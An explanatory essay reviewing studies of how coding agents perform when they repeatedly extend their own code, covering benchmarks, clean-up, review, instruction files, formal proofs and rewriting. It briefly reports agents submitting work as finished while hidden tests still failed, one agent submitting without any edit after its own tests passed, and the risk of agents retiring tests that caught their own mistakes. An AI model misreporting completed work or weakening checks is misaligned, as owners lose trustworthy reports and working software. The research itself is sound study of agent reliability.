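Strict scoring penalizes the same error repeatedly. In a problem about a server that runs commands, Claude Opus 4.6's code wrongly rejected a valid kind of file content at the third checkpoint and failed 10 of 103 tests. At the fifth checkpoint it failed 10 of 187. The agent had apparently added two more features without breaking anything else, but it scored zero on the third, fourth and fifth checkpoints.

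The isolated score removes most of this effect and roughly doubles GPT-6 Astra's result, from 32 checkpoints to 62, so carried-over failures explain a good part of the low strict scores. They don't explain why two-thirds of checkpoints fail even in isolation, although new features run on top of old code, so problems in that code may indirectly cause some of those failures too.

*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) is even harsher and ends the run at the first failed round, on the grounds that an agent continuing from a broken program is being tested on both recovering from damage and preserving what works. SlopCodeBench lets the agent continue but never tells it that anything is wrong. In practice a user would complain, and a complaint counts as a legitimate request. The strict score therefore measures how well agents avoid mistakes and find them unprompted, which is harder than repairing a reported fault.

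The scores also include failures unrelated to extending code. GPT-5.5 strictly solved at least one checkpoint in only 18 of the 36 problems, so in the other 18 it must have failed the first checkpoint, when there was no earlier code to extend.

### Unclear requests and impossible standards

Many of those first failures probably come from details that the agent had to guess. In the backup problem, early agents ignored an ordering that appeared in the examples and could not pass any checkpoint that depended on it. The search problem's third checkpoint also shows one sorting rule only by example. A human developer would ask about details like these. Orlanski describes the typical failure as a wrong inference about formats, validation or error messages rather than a faulty algorithm.

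Orlanski and colleagues checked for unfair tests by trying each checkpoint with an agent, rewriting ambiguous cases and having a second author review every problem. But they have published no scores for human developers under the same rules, so nobody knows how far 16% is below a competent person's score. They also dropped problems that strong agents could solve in one attempt, which lowers the scores by design.

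Grading is also strict. In a problem about digital circuits, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 553 of 557 tests at the final checkpoint, and the checkpoint still counted as unsolved. Scores depend on the choice of problems too. HumanLayer, a company that sells tools for working with coding agents, ran six problems with 30 checkpoints. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, Claude Fable and GPT Sol models each strictly passed 10 of the 30 checkpoints (33%). The company calls the sample too small to be conclusive, and the results are not comparable with those from the full benchmark.

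Strict scores are a poor estimate of how often an agent does something useful, because they reflect a standard closer to what payroll software needs than to what a tennis club would accept in its software.

### Do cleaner programs pass more tests?

If erosion made programs harder to extend, agents that wrote cleaner code should pass more checkpoints. Across the 34 runs listed with both an erosion figure and a strict score, the correlation between the two is about −0.19. Cleaner runs did slightly better, but erosion accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores. Even that link may exist because stronger models write cleaner code.

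The extremes are more striking. The cleanest run on the list, GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, has an erosion of 0.28 and a strict score of 9.2%. The most eroded, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, has an erosion of 0.79 and the second-highest strict score, 15.3%. Comparing two settings of the same model does not settle the matter:

| Model | Effort | Erosion | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 0.70 | 14.8% |
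| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 0.56 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.70 | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.50 | 12.8% |

More effort made both models' code cleaner, but it raised one strict score and lowered the other.

Results for whole runs could hide a link between a program's erosion at one checkpoint and its pass rate at the next. Orlanski and colleagues looked for one and found a correlation of −0.018, which is practically none. They tried nine versions of the erosion formula, with different cutoffs and weights for length, and the strongest correlation was only −0.136. Line count alone had a stronger correlation, at −0.212.

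The best evidence comes from *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), an experiment that deliberately changed the code's structure. Four models worked through 35 SlopCodeBench problems. In one group, the agent received a message after each edit naming every function it had just changed whose complexity was above 6. A control group received equally frequent reminders without measurements. The messages kept erosion at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, whereas GPT-6 Luna, the worst of the four, ended at 0.70 with reminders alone.

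The hidden-test results hardly changed. With messages about both complexity and test coverage, the share of tests passed was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group (95% interval: 3.6 points lower to 0.1 higher). A second statistical model suggested a small loss, so the intervention may have made the code slightly less correct.

This doesn't prove that poor structure is harmless. Much of the improvement came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use helper functions back into their callers, only 8 to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the four models. Erosion may therefore be a poor measure of how hard a program is to change, in which case reducing it to zero would prove little. They also note that many failures come from misread specifications and missed edge cases, which tidy code does not prevent.

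Their other explanation is scale. They expect simpler code to help in much larger programs, after many more changes than the eight that the longest problems allow. Claude Opus 4.5's solution to the circuit problem grew from 627 lines at the first checkpoint to 5,204 at the eighth. An agent can still search a program of that size in minutes, so it may not need good structure to find the code it needs.

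## Do later changes fail because the code is messy or because it is already broken?

Agents get worse results as they keep extending their own programs, but the structural erosion that Orlanski and colleagues measured barely predicts which steps fail. Those steps may instead fail because an earlier step had already broken the code.

Suppose an agent adds split payments to the tennis club's booking site and later fails to add a junior discount. The split payments may work but leave the payment rules in three places, one of which the agent missed when it added the discount. Pan and colleagues call this code debt, meaning that the code is harder to build on even if it works. Alternatively, split payments may never have worked for groups of three, and the discount fails because it relies on the same faulty sum. In that case the agent has an inherited test failure, which is a test of earlier work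 that already fails before the next change begins. Restructuring the code would remove code debt but would not correct the sum.

A single long series of changes does not show whether an agent's later changes fail because the code is messy or because it is already broken. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine models 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 large steps on the agent's own code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got every step right in only 18.5% of its attempts. The chains average about eight steps, so an agent with a constant 82% chance of passing each step would score about the same, even if its earlier work never got in the way. If later steps did fail more often, the later requests might be harder. To separate these causes, researchers have to hold the request fixed and change the code underneath it.

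### The same request on two versions of the code

Pan and colleagues did this with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode has three real maintenance events in their original order. The researchers replayed the developers' patches and kept only episodes in which the tests from all earlier events still passed after each patch, apart from a few tests of behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose. If an earlier test fails during an agent's run, the developers' history is therefore not the cause.

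Each agent then handled the second and third events twice, once on top of the developers' patches and once on top of its own earlier work. The request, model, agent program, limits and hidden tests were the same in both runs, and every event began in a fresh session. Testing five agent programs with two models each gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

Some pairs differ by luck, since an agent can solve a task on one attempt and miss it on the next. Both runs start from identical code at the first event, so the difference in their results at that point measures luck. The runs in which agents would later build on their own work did 1.8 percentage points better there, so luck does not explain why they did worse afterwards.

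| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved | Solved with all earlier tests passing, from developers' code | The same, from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later events | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Agents solved fewer new tasks on their own code in all ten combinations of program and model. The gap was 4.0 points at the second event and 7.2 at the third, where the code contained two earlier agent changes instead of one. Requiring the earlier tests to pass as well widened the overall gap from 5.6 to 14.0 points.

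Part of the 14-point gap comes from the scoring. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's starting code already failed earlier tests, and a run that does not repair those failures cannot get full marks however well it handles the new request. The number of new tasks solved also drops, and this scoring problem does not affect that measure. The pairs with broken starting code account for about 92% of that drop.

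### What the inherited failures look like

"Broken" covers several things here. In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous event, so the feature was missing. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Another 26% involved names or function signatures that did not match the tests, and Pan and colleagues could not classify the rest.

The mismatched names may make the comparison unfair, since an agent could build a working feature and fail only because the developers had called a function something else. Even when Pan and colleagues looked only at inherited code that ran but gave wrong results, however, agents' solve rate on new tasks was 4.4 points lower than when they started from the developers' code (95% interval 1.0 to 7.7).

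In one case, Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, repeated its own earlier mistake even though the faulty code was short and easy to read. It had to add a function that reads a patch from a text string. The developers wrapped the string so that the program could read it like a file. The agent split it into lines, which dropped the line endings, and failed hidden tests. The next request was to let the program's main class accept strings too. When the agent started from the developers' code, it wrapped the string and passed. When it started from its own code, it copied its earlier line splitting and failed for the same reason.

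### Do agents fail because the code is broken?

Pan and colleagues sorted the starting code into working and broken after the fact, so something else about those projects could have caused the failures. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose the starting state. They collected 198 attempts that earlier agents had submitted as finished although hidden tests still failed, then gave other agents the same request, starting from either the original code or the failed attempt. Nobody told the agents that the attempt had failed.

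Most of these attempts on code repositories were nearly right, with the median one passing 98.4% of the hidden tests, but all five models did much worse when they started from one of them than when they started afresh. On the repository tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 72.2% to 20.0% and GPT-6 Sol from 65.6% to 33.5%. When an agent failed after inheriting an attempt, the same tests usually failed at the end as at the beginning (in 59 to 88% of cases, depending on the model), although the same models passed most of those tests when they started afresh. One agent inspected the inherited work, ran the project's own tests, saw them pass and submitted without editing any files.

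Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias. Agents judge how much is left to do from the existing work, without going back to the request to check what is missing. Tangled code is an unlikely explanation, because the agents mostly did not try to change it. In failed runs they kept 86 to 99% of the inherited lines, and none started over. The setting differs from ordinary maintenance in that the agent receives the unfinished request itself, not a new one that depends on it.

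Stronger models show a similar pattern on new requests. In *FeatureArc*, ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, extended single features through 2 to 10 stages. They delivered the next stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a stage that passed, compared with 22.6% after one that failed. Most of the gap remains when agents are compared on the same stage of the same task (72.6% against 29.0%), so harder features do not account for it. Differences in agent ability still could, because weaker agents fail both stages more often and the benchmark has no runs that start from developers' code to rule this out.

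The agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Claude Opus 5.5 failed less often than the others but was no better at noticing, missing 95.2% of its earlier errors. This suggests that noticing an error is harder for agents than fixing it, and that they could often fix the errors they knew about.

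*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap than Pan and colleagues did. In chains of mostly three bugs, seven models fixed an average of 58.9% of bugs when they started from developers' code and 36.5% when they started from their own. In the configuration the researchers analysed most closely, 48% of the failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same model had fixed when it started from the developers' code. Where the researchers could trace such a failure to one shared file, the earlier fix had done too little about nine times as often as it had done too much.

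Two features of the benchmark probably inflate that gap. Jin and colleagues chose chains of bugs whose fixes overlap in the same files, functions or classes, whereas over a quarter of the later events in SWE-Maintain are independent of the earlier ones. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that some later tests rely on supporting work that the earlier bug reports never mentioned. An agent can therefore fail those tests because it left out work nobody asked for, which the software's owner would not regard as breaking it.

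### What happens when the inherited code works

The disadvantage of starting from the agent's own code disappeared in the 647 pairs where that code passed all earlier tests. In some of these pairs, an earlier change might have already done part of the next task, so Pan and colleagues ran the next event's tests before the agent began. They removed ten tasks that were already solved and 18 that could not run, which left 619 pairs. Agents starting from their own code were 2.7 percentage points more likely to complete the new task with all earlier tests passing than agents starting from the developers' code. The 95% interval runs from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

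Pan and colleagues conclude from this that any disadvantage is at most half a point. That holds for the combined measure, but the interval for new tasks alone runs from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better, so messier code could still make results on new tasks two or three points worse.

In a separate experiment, *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) varied messiness directly, using six pairs of repositories that behaved alike but differed in tidiness. Agents made each pair by degrading a clean project, for instance by copying logic and adding dead code, or by cleaning up a messy one. Both versions had to pass the same or nearly the same tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, without knowing which one it had.

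The agent passed about the same share of hidden tests on the cleaner versions (91.3%) as on the messier ones (92.1%). On the cleaner code, though, it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, and that owners pay for) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The savings came from tasks that spanned several modules, whereas splitting up one very complex function often just gave the agent more places to look. Results varied widely by task, and on 11 of 27 the agent read more tokens in the cleaner version.

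Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, whose code checker defined "clean" in the experiment, so their finding that clean code does not improve correctness runs against their employer's interest. The repositories had 26,000 to 137,000 lines, far more than the typical project in SWE-Maintain. But each task was a single change, and nobody has shown whether the 7 or 8% saving grows as changes accumulate.

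### Which earlier changes helped the next one?

Among the 619 pairs with working code, there were 53 where the agent succeeded only when it started from its own code and 36 where it succeeded only when it started from the developers' code. To find what separated these cases, Pan and colleagues compared properties of the agent's earlier change with those of the developers' change for the same request.

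| Property of the agent's earlier change | Link with later success or effort |
|---|---|
| Touched functions that the next task had to modify | More successes from the agent's own code alone, and lower cost |
| Less complex code in the changed parts | More successes from the agent's own code alone |
| More changed lines than the developers | None found |
| Different files from the developers | None found |
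| More code elsewhere that depends on the changed parts | None found |
| Files that have usually changed together in the past | None found |

The location of the change mattered most. A one-standard-deviation increase in its overlap with the functions the next task needed was associated with 2.2 times the odds of succeeding on a task the agent had failed when starting from the developers' code, and with 14% fewer tokens. At the booking site, an agent that had already reworked the refund function for split payments would have less to find and reshape when the club asked for a junior discount. An agent cannot plan for this because it would need to know which functions the next request will involve.

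No code property predicted the cases in which an agent's own code hindered it, but with only 36 such cases, the test could have missed real effects. For dependent code, the interval runs from about a third lower odds of failure to more than five times higher odds. Lower complexity did go with more successes, which is in tension with the conclusion that agents leave no code debt. But Pan and colleagues ran 24 of these comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one positive result, and they call the analysis exploratory.

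### A gap that remains when the tests pass

Patel, Hou and colleagues reached a less reassuring result in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps. First, they delete the bodies of the functions that the task concerns, leaving only the names and inputs, and have an agent rewrite them from a description. The rewritten code must pass every existing test but still fail the tests for the original request. Then the same model attempts that request once on the agent's version and once on the developers' version.

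The gap remained after the filter removed known inherited failures, which suggests those failures are not the whole problem. The table gives the change in tasks solved, in percentage points, when a model built on agent-written code. Patel and colleagues drew 1,377 tasks from the four benchmarks, but the comparison uses only those where all four models passed the filter.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
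|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Twelve of the 16 results are negative. The FeatBench row covers only 16 tasks and the Multilingual row not many more, so a single task moves their figures by 6 and 3 points respectively. SWE-bench Pro has more tasks and larger changes, and its results are more convincing. The average loss was 4 points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

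Patel and colleagues then examined 405 cases in which a model solved the follow-up request on only one of the two versions. In about 65% of them, that version was the developers' code. They used twelve features, including cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and line count, in a statistical model to predict on which version the request would be solved. None of these measures, taken on the rewritten code, helped predict the outcome.

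One property of the agent-written code did help predict failure. If the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors, the odds that a later change succeeded only on the developers' version were 1.83 times as high (95% interval: 1.15 to 2.92). Suppose the developers' booking function rejects a request without a member number, while the agent's version books the court for a guest. The existing tests all pass because none of them omits the number. When the club later asks for a report of rejected bookings, the report is empty.

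This explanation is only partial. A language model labelled these differences, and a person who checked 50 of the labels found 48 correct on this point. The same model traced the failures and linked only 20.6% of 262 cases directly to a changed behaviour that survived into the second step. Roughly three-quarters failed for reasons nobody has identified. The twelve features together predicted the winning version only weakly.

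This result makes the distinction between messy and broken code less clear. A function may be as tidy as the original and pass every test but handle a missing member number differently, and a later request can depend on that difference. The healthy group in SWE-Maintain could also contain such code, since "passes all earlier tests" covers only tested behaviour.

CodeThread gives an agent little opportunity to make a structural mess, because the developers' design stays in place and the description specifies which functions to write and even which steps to follow. So its null result on code metrics concerns small differences inside a few functions. Models may also have seen the developers' code in training, which could make that code easier for them to extend. Pan and colleagues argue that this advantage would have shown up in their healthy group, and it did not.

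### Four reasons for caution about SWE-Maintain

**The agents' earlier work determined which cases are in the healthy group.** Their starting code passed because they had handled the earlier events well, and those events were probably the easier ones. When agents started from the developers' code, they fully succeeded on 54.3% of the next tasks in this group but only 23.7% in the broken group. This does not bias the result within the healthy group, because each comparison uses the same task on both sides, but it does limit what the result covers. On an easy request, the agent's change probably looks much like the developers'. Awkward solutions are probably more common on hard requests, and most of those are in the broken group.

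Sorting this way can also hide the damage done by messy code. If an awkward first change leads the agent to break something in the second, the third change counts as starting from broken code, so any failure there is attributed to the breakage rather than to the awkward code that caused it.

**Over three events, the agent has little of its own code to build on.** The developers' patches typically changed 17 lines, and the median project had 1,744. If agents' changes are about as large, the agent will have written about 2% of the code when the third event starts, so any effect of its messy code would have to come from that 2%.

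The projects are small enough for agents to search quickly, so poor structure may do little harm there. The experiment by Trivedi and Schmitt eases this concern for single changes, but not for long sequences of them.

Pan and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which were not the strongest models. Stronger models would leave less broken code for later changes to build on, so a larger share of their failures might come from the structure of the code. The *FeatureArc* results suggest that this shift has not happened yet. Inherited defects played a part in 73.8% of the later stages that Claude Opus 5.5 failed, close to the average for all ten agents.

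### How code debt could appear later

Some evidence suggests that agents create the conditions for technical debt. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) tests agents on chains of requests in which earlier functions could serve later ones. Between the second request and the last, the rate at which agents reused their own functions fell by 8 to 24 points in every configuration, even though the requests kept listing those functions. Over the same span, more chains came to contain functions that the agent had written a second time.

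These duplicates do little harm until a request changes a rule that exists in two places and the agent updates only one. A three-event episode may never include such a request, but one becomes more likely with each further change. The resulting mistake will look like a new regression rather than a consequence of technical debt.

Messy code may also make changes more expensive before it makes them fail. Pan and colleagues found that agents used only about 3% more tokens on their own code, but they compared effort only where both runs succeeded, which leaves out the cases where an agent struggled most. A saving of 7 to 8% from clean code would hardly matter to an owner, but if the gap grew steadily with the number of changes, it would eventually violate the condition that the cost of a change should not rise.

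Very small effects can matter over a long run. Suppose each inherited change lowered the chance of solving the next task by 0.02 percentage points. At the third event the loss would be 0.04 points, far too small to detect with 1,996 pairs. If the effect kept adding up at the same rate, the loss would be 35 points after the 1,750 changes of a seven-year run. Nobody has shown that the effect adds up this way, but a forecast that applies the failure and repair rates from these short chains to thousands of changes assumes the effect is zero.

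## Can clean-up, stronger tests or rewriting stop the decline?

When agents build on their own code, most of the decline comes from earlier work that is already broken, and messy code may add to it over longer runs. Tests and proofs should stop a broken change from becoming the starting point for the next one, while restructuring and written coding rules should keep the code easy to change. Rewriting discards the old code along with its faults.

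### Cleaning up after every feature

Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin tested clean-up directly. In each run, an agent built a small Python package for handling cases in a fresh repository, with features such as handoffs between staff, consent, access permissions and priority ranking. After ten features, it received a previously unseen request to divide the cases into regions by postcode and require a manager to approve handoffs between regions.

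GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each made 21 runs under five arrangements, for 315 runs in total:

- **Features only.** Nothing happens between one feature and the next.
- **Clean-up.** After each feature, a session removes duplication, splits complex functions, adds tests and rewrites a short design note for the next session.
- **Read-only review.** After each feature, a session inspects the code and leaves a note, but cannot edit anything.
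- **Longer sessions.** The agent gets the same time and spending limits as in the clean-up arrangement, all in one feature session.
- **Repair.** After each feature, a session checks the code against earlier specifications and fixes whatever no longer meets them.

Clean-up improved the code's structure. None of the 63 cleaned programs contained a function with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. But after ten features, the cleaned programs passed only 1.19 percentage points more of the 127 hidden tests than the programs from longer sessions (95% interval 0.10 to 2.22). Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin had set ten points as the smallest useful gain, which was impossible because the programs from longer sessions already passed 97% of the tests. Nearly all of the 1.19-point gain came from GPT-6.1 Sol, which finished the ranking feature more often with clean-up.

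| | Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed, features only | 99.4% | 99.2% | 91.6% |
| Hidden tests passed, clean-up | 99.7% | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| Change request completed, features only | 21 of 21 | 6 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Change request completed, clean-up | 21 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 17 of 21, one unknown |
| Change request completed, read-only review | 21 of 21 | 16 of 21 | 17 of 21, one unknown |
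| Cost of the ten features with clean-up, relative to features only | 2.1 times | 2.2 times | 1.8 times |

The clean-up did not pay for itself. Afterwards, the change request cost slightly more for Sonnet and Gemini and about one cent less for GPT-6.1 Sol. The clean-up sessions for GPT-6.1 Sol had cost an extra $1.31, so even if the saving is real, it would take about 150 more changes to recover the money. Ten features may be too few for messy code to become expensive.

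### Why so little broke

Only one of the 315 runs still had a regression after its ten features. In that run, Gemini broke a consent rule at the seventh feature and never fixed it. Two rules that applied in all five arrangements probably explain much of the contrast with the steady losses on SlopCodeBench. When a feature session failed, the controlling program discarded its work and went back to the last version that passed. Later sessions also had to keep every accepted test passing, and they had almost no freedom to edit those tests.

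These rules stop new features from inheriting failures in tested behaviour. An agent could break the consent rules halfway through a session, but if an accepted test covered them, the broken version would not become the starting point for the next feature.

The ratchet turns some breakages into missing features, because discarding a failed session keeps the old behaviour but leaves the request unfinished. In the features-only arrangement, only 23 of 63 programs passed all 127 tests. An unfinished request still counts towards the break rate, even though the owner of a payroll system would much rather wait for a feature than pay people the wrong amount.

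Locked tests can also block legitimate work. In many of GPT-6.1 Sol's runs, an early test required a read-only view of the data to reject any operation outside a fixed list. The ranking feature added a new operation to that view, which broke the test, and the agent could not edit the test. Some sessions ended with the agent asking for permission when nobody was there to respond. Ranking was missing from 16 of the model's 21 features-only programs.

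A maintainer would face this conflict regularly over seven years, because old tests check requirements that have since changed, such as the tennis club's one-day cancellation limit. An agent therefore needs the authority to retire tests, but it could then also retire a test that has just caught its own mistake. As a sensible compromise, the repair arrangement let the agent correct a test that an agent had written, but only if it cited a specification that contradicted the test and recorded the reason. GPT-6.1 Sol completed all ten features in 12 of 21 runs under this arrangement, compared with 5 in the features-only arrangement. However, clean-up without that exception also reached 12, and nobody traced how the successful runs got past the test.

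It is unclear how much the ratchet helped because every arrangement used it. The package was small, its specifications came with examples, and the agents started with no old code to damage. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin also made unregistered changes to the plan, and 55 unresolved charges leave the cost figures incomplete.

Software can also pass its tests without doing what its owner wanted. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin cite an experiment in which agents received feedback from the tests as they worked, yet in seven of twelve runs they left out or never used a library that the task required. Agents can also check software by using it before they change it. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin describe a routine from Anthropic in which each new session starts a chat application, sends a message and waits for a reply before adding anything. Agents seldom notice earlier errors unprompted,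 so a routine like this seems worth the small effort, though it only checks the features it uses.

### When review beat editing

Gemini completed the change request in 16 of 21 runs after read-only review, twice as many as after clean-up. When it failed, the cause was usually a view that should have let outside contractors read data but not change it. Gemini's code blocked the write operations that existed when it wrote the view, but not those that the change request added.

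This is the reverse of GPT-6.1 Sol's problem, where a test rejected everything new, including a legitimate feature. Complexity metrics would not reveal either mistake, and Gemini's cleaned-up code scored almost perfectly on all of them. An agent told to preserve behaviour during a clean-up has no reason to question a permission rule that is too loose, but a reviewer might.

The evidence for review is weak, though. The gap between 16 and 8 has a p-value of 0.03 on its own, but 0.22 after correcting for the eight comparisons of this kind. Review made no difference for Sonnet, which already succeeded every time. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it did no better than clean-up. Nobody checked which review notes, if any, led to the better permission code.

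### Agents that look for code to restructure

Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin scheduled clean-up after every feature, whether or not the code needed it, whereas Meta's RACER looks for code that needs it. Mockus and colleagues describe how RACER searches the company's code for unused functions, outdated interfaces, warnings from quality tools and functions with high cyclomatic complexity, and turns each finding into a task. A coding agent then follows one of more than 500 runbooks, which are structured prompts that engineers have written, each for one type of clean-up. For a complex function, the agent keeps editing and compiling until the complexity falls or it gives up. Automatic graders and a reviewing agent check the result, and then an engineer accepts, edits or rejects it.

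Mockus and colleagues credit RACER with 15% of clean-up changes, although the share appears to be about 13% by their own counts if the total includes RACER's changes. RACER started fewer than 1% of all the changes that landed at Meta in those months. Engineers spent 4% as much time on a RACER change that landed without edits as on an ordinary change, 34% as much on one they had to edit, and 76% as much on a clean-up done by hand. These figures cover only changes that landed, and the paper gives no rejection rate, so readers outside Meta can't tell how much of RACER's output was unusable.

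Mockus and colleagues also measured how long engineers took to change files before and after restructuring, which matters more for long-term maintenance. That time fell about 5% more for files restructured by RACER than for files restructured by people. This is good evidence that RACER's clean-up is roughly as useful as a person's, though RACER may have picked easier files.

Time per change fell by about 18% in both groups, but the study can't show that clean-up caused the fall because it had no group of files that nobody restructured. Better tools or anything else that changed at Meta could explain it. The follow-up also lasted only two months, and people made most of the later changes. RACER handles a narrow kind of upkeep, and Mockus and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to deep architectural changes. An agent-run system would need such changes if its original design stopped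 fitting its purpose.

### Do instruction files help?

Many projects now keep a file of instructions for coding agents in the repository, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The instructions might include avoiding unexplained numbers in code or running the style checker before finishing. An agent that remembers nothing from earlier sessions can read the file each time, which in principle keeps design choices consistent across sessions.

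Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, found a large difference between projects with and without such files. They first used 441 private repositories from 27 companies to build a scale of how thoroughly a team configures its AI tools. They then applied the scale to 509 open-source projects that had adopted coding agents, and estimated how each group changed relative to similar projects that had not. Their main comparison covers projects where an agent was the first AI coding tool:

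| Change after adopting agents | No committed files | Committed files |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings from a code checker | +24% | +14% |
| Duplicated code | +15% | +14% |
| Commits per month | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added per month | +48% | +69% |

The projects with files gained less complexity even though they added more code, so a slower pace of work does not explain the difference, but several other things could.

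The biggest problem is timing, because only 3.8% of the projects with files in this group had committed one before they started using the agent. Most added the files alongside the agent or later, so the files cannot have shaped the agent's early work. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that teams may have added rules because quality was already slipping, in which case the true benefit is larger than it looks. It's also possible that the teams that wrote rules reviewed more carefully, tested more or paid for better models.

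The two groups differed from the start. The median project with files had 174 GitHub stars, compared with 55 for projects without. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with instruction files in 66.2% of popular repositories and 50.2% of less popular ones.

The gap could also be due to chance. Each group's rise in complexity is clearly above zero, but both estimates are imprecise. If they are independent, the difference between them is only about 1.3 times its standard error, too small to rule out chance.

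Controlled tests are less encouraging. *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, by Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, compared agents on the same tasks with and without instruction files. The files did not significantly raise the share of tasks solved, and they increased the cost by over 20%, according to the summary in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026). Developer-written files did better than model-written ones on one of the two benchmarks. These were single tasks, so they can't show whether instructions slow the decline in code quality over many changes. The closest evidence on that is the SlopCodeBench prompting study, where instructions made the code cleaner at the start but barely changed how fast it got worse.

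Instruction files also need maintenance, because a rule that still describes last year's payment code could mislead every agent that reads it. In the company repositories, teams committed 73.8% of their AI configuration files once and never edited them. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) examines how instructions instead pile up over time in 1,867 public repositories.

### Proofs that cover every input

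A machine-checked proof covers every input within stated limits, while a test checks only one example. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof. At the booking site, a test might try to book court 2 twice for six o'clock, while a proof could establish that no sequence of requests ever produces two overlapping bookings for the same court.

According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), such verification was until recently too expensive for almost everyone. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many semi-random inputs to try to make it crash. It turned each test into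 a formal statement that no input can cause a crash, and then proved it. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 test programs, to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, each program is guaranteed to exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs don't show that a program's output is correct, since a refund function that always returns zero would also run without crashing.

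Proving that a program's output is correct requires a precise definition of correct output, which some software has. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard. In Lehman's terms, zlib is close to an S-type program. The booking site is E-type, and no standard defines a fair cancellation rule.

A program can still have bugs after its output is proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language of the proof. The proof had assumed that the runtime worked. A second bug, described in a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), let an attacker make the program unavailable because nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. Fuzzing found very little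 else wrong with the code.

A proof can preserve a property through any number of changes, as long as the agent has to prove it again each time. The Anthropic proofs concern compiled code, so every edit creates a new program to verify, and their value to a maintainer depends on how easily an agent can redo them. An owner could sensibly choose a few properties that should never change, such as no double bookings and no payment without a matching booking, and reject any change that breaks one. This would stop some of the worst inherited failures.

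Formal proofs cannot ensure that two kinds of maintenance are done correctly. When a request changes what the software should do, somebody has to change the specification, and an agent that writes a wrong specification can then prove that the code meets it. When a site's payment company changes its interface, payments can stop working even though every proof about the site remains valid, because the proofs rely on a model of the old interface.

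### Throwing the code away

If an agent can rebuild a whole program cheaply, messy code may not matter, because the owner can keep the specification and periodically replace everything else. Whether this pays depends on the cost of a rewrite, *R*, and on how much each change adds to the cost of every later one, *g*. If the owner rewrites after every *n* changes, the extra cost per change is roughly

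*R*/*n* + *g* × *n*/2

The first term spreads the rewrite over *n* changes, and the second is the average slowdown between rewrites. Their total is lowest when *n* = √(2*R*/*g*), where it equals √(2*Rg*). This minimum doesn't grow with the number of changes, so regular rewriting would keep the total per change constant as long as *R* and *g* stay the same.

In the earlier example of the hurried developer, shortcuts plus a rewrite every ten changes or so would beat careful work only if a full rewrite took less than about five hours. A human team could not rewrite a sizeable program that quickly, but agents have made rewriting cheaper. In the experiment by Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, each run built a ten-feature package from nothing and then extended it, at an average cost of about two dollars. For software that small, code debt already hardly matters if the specification is complete.

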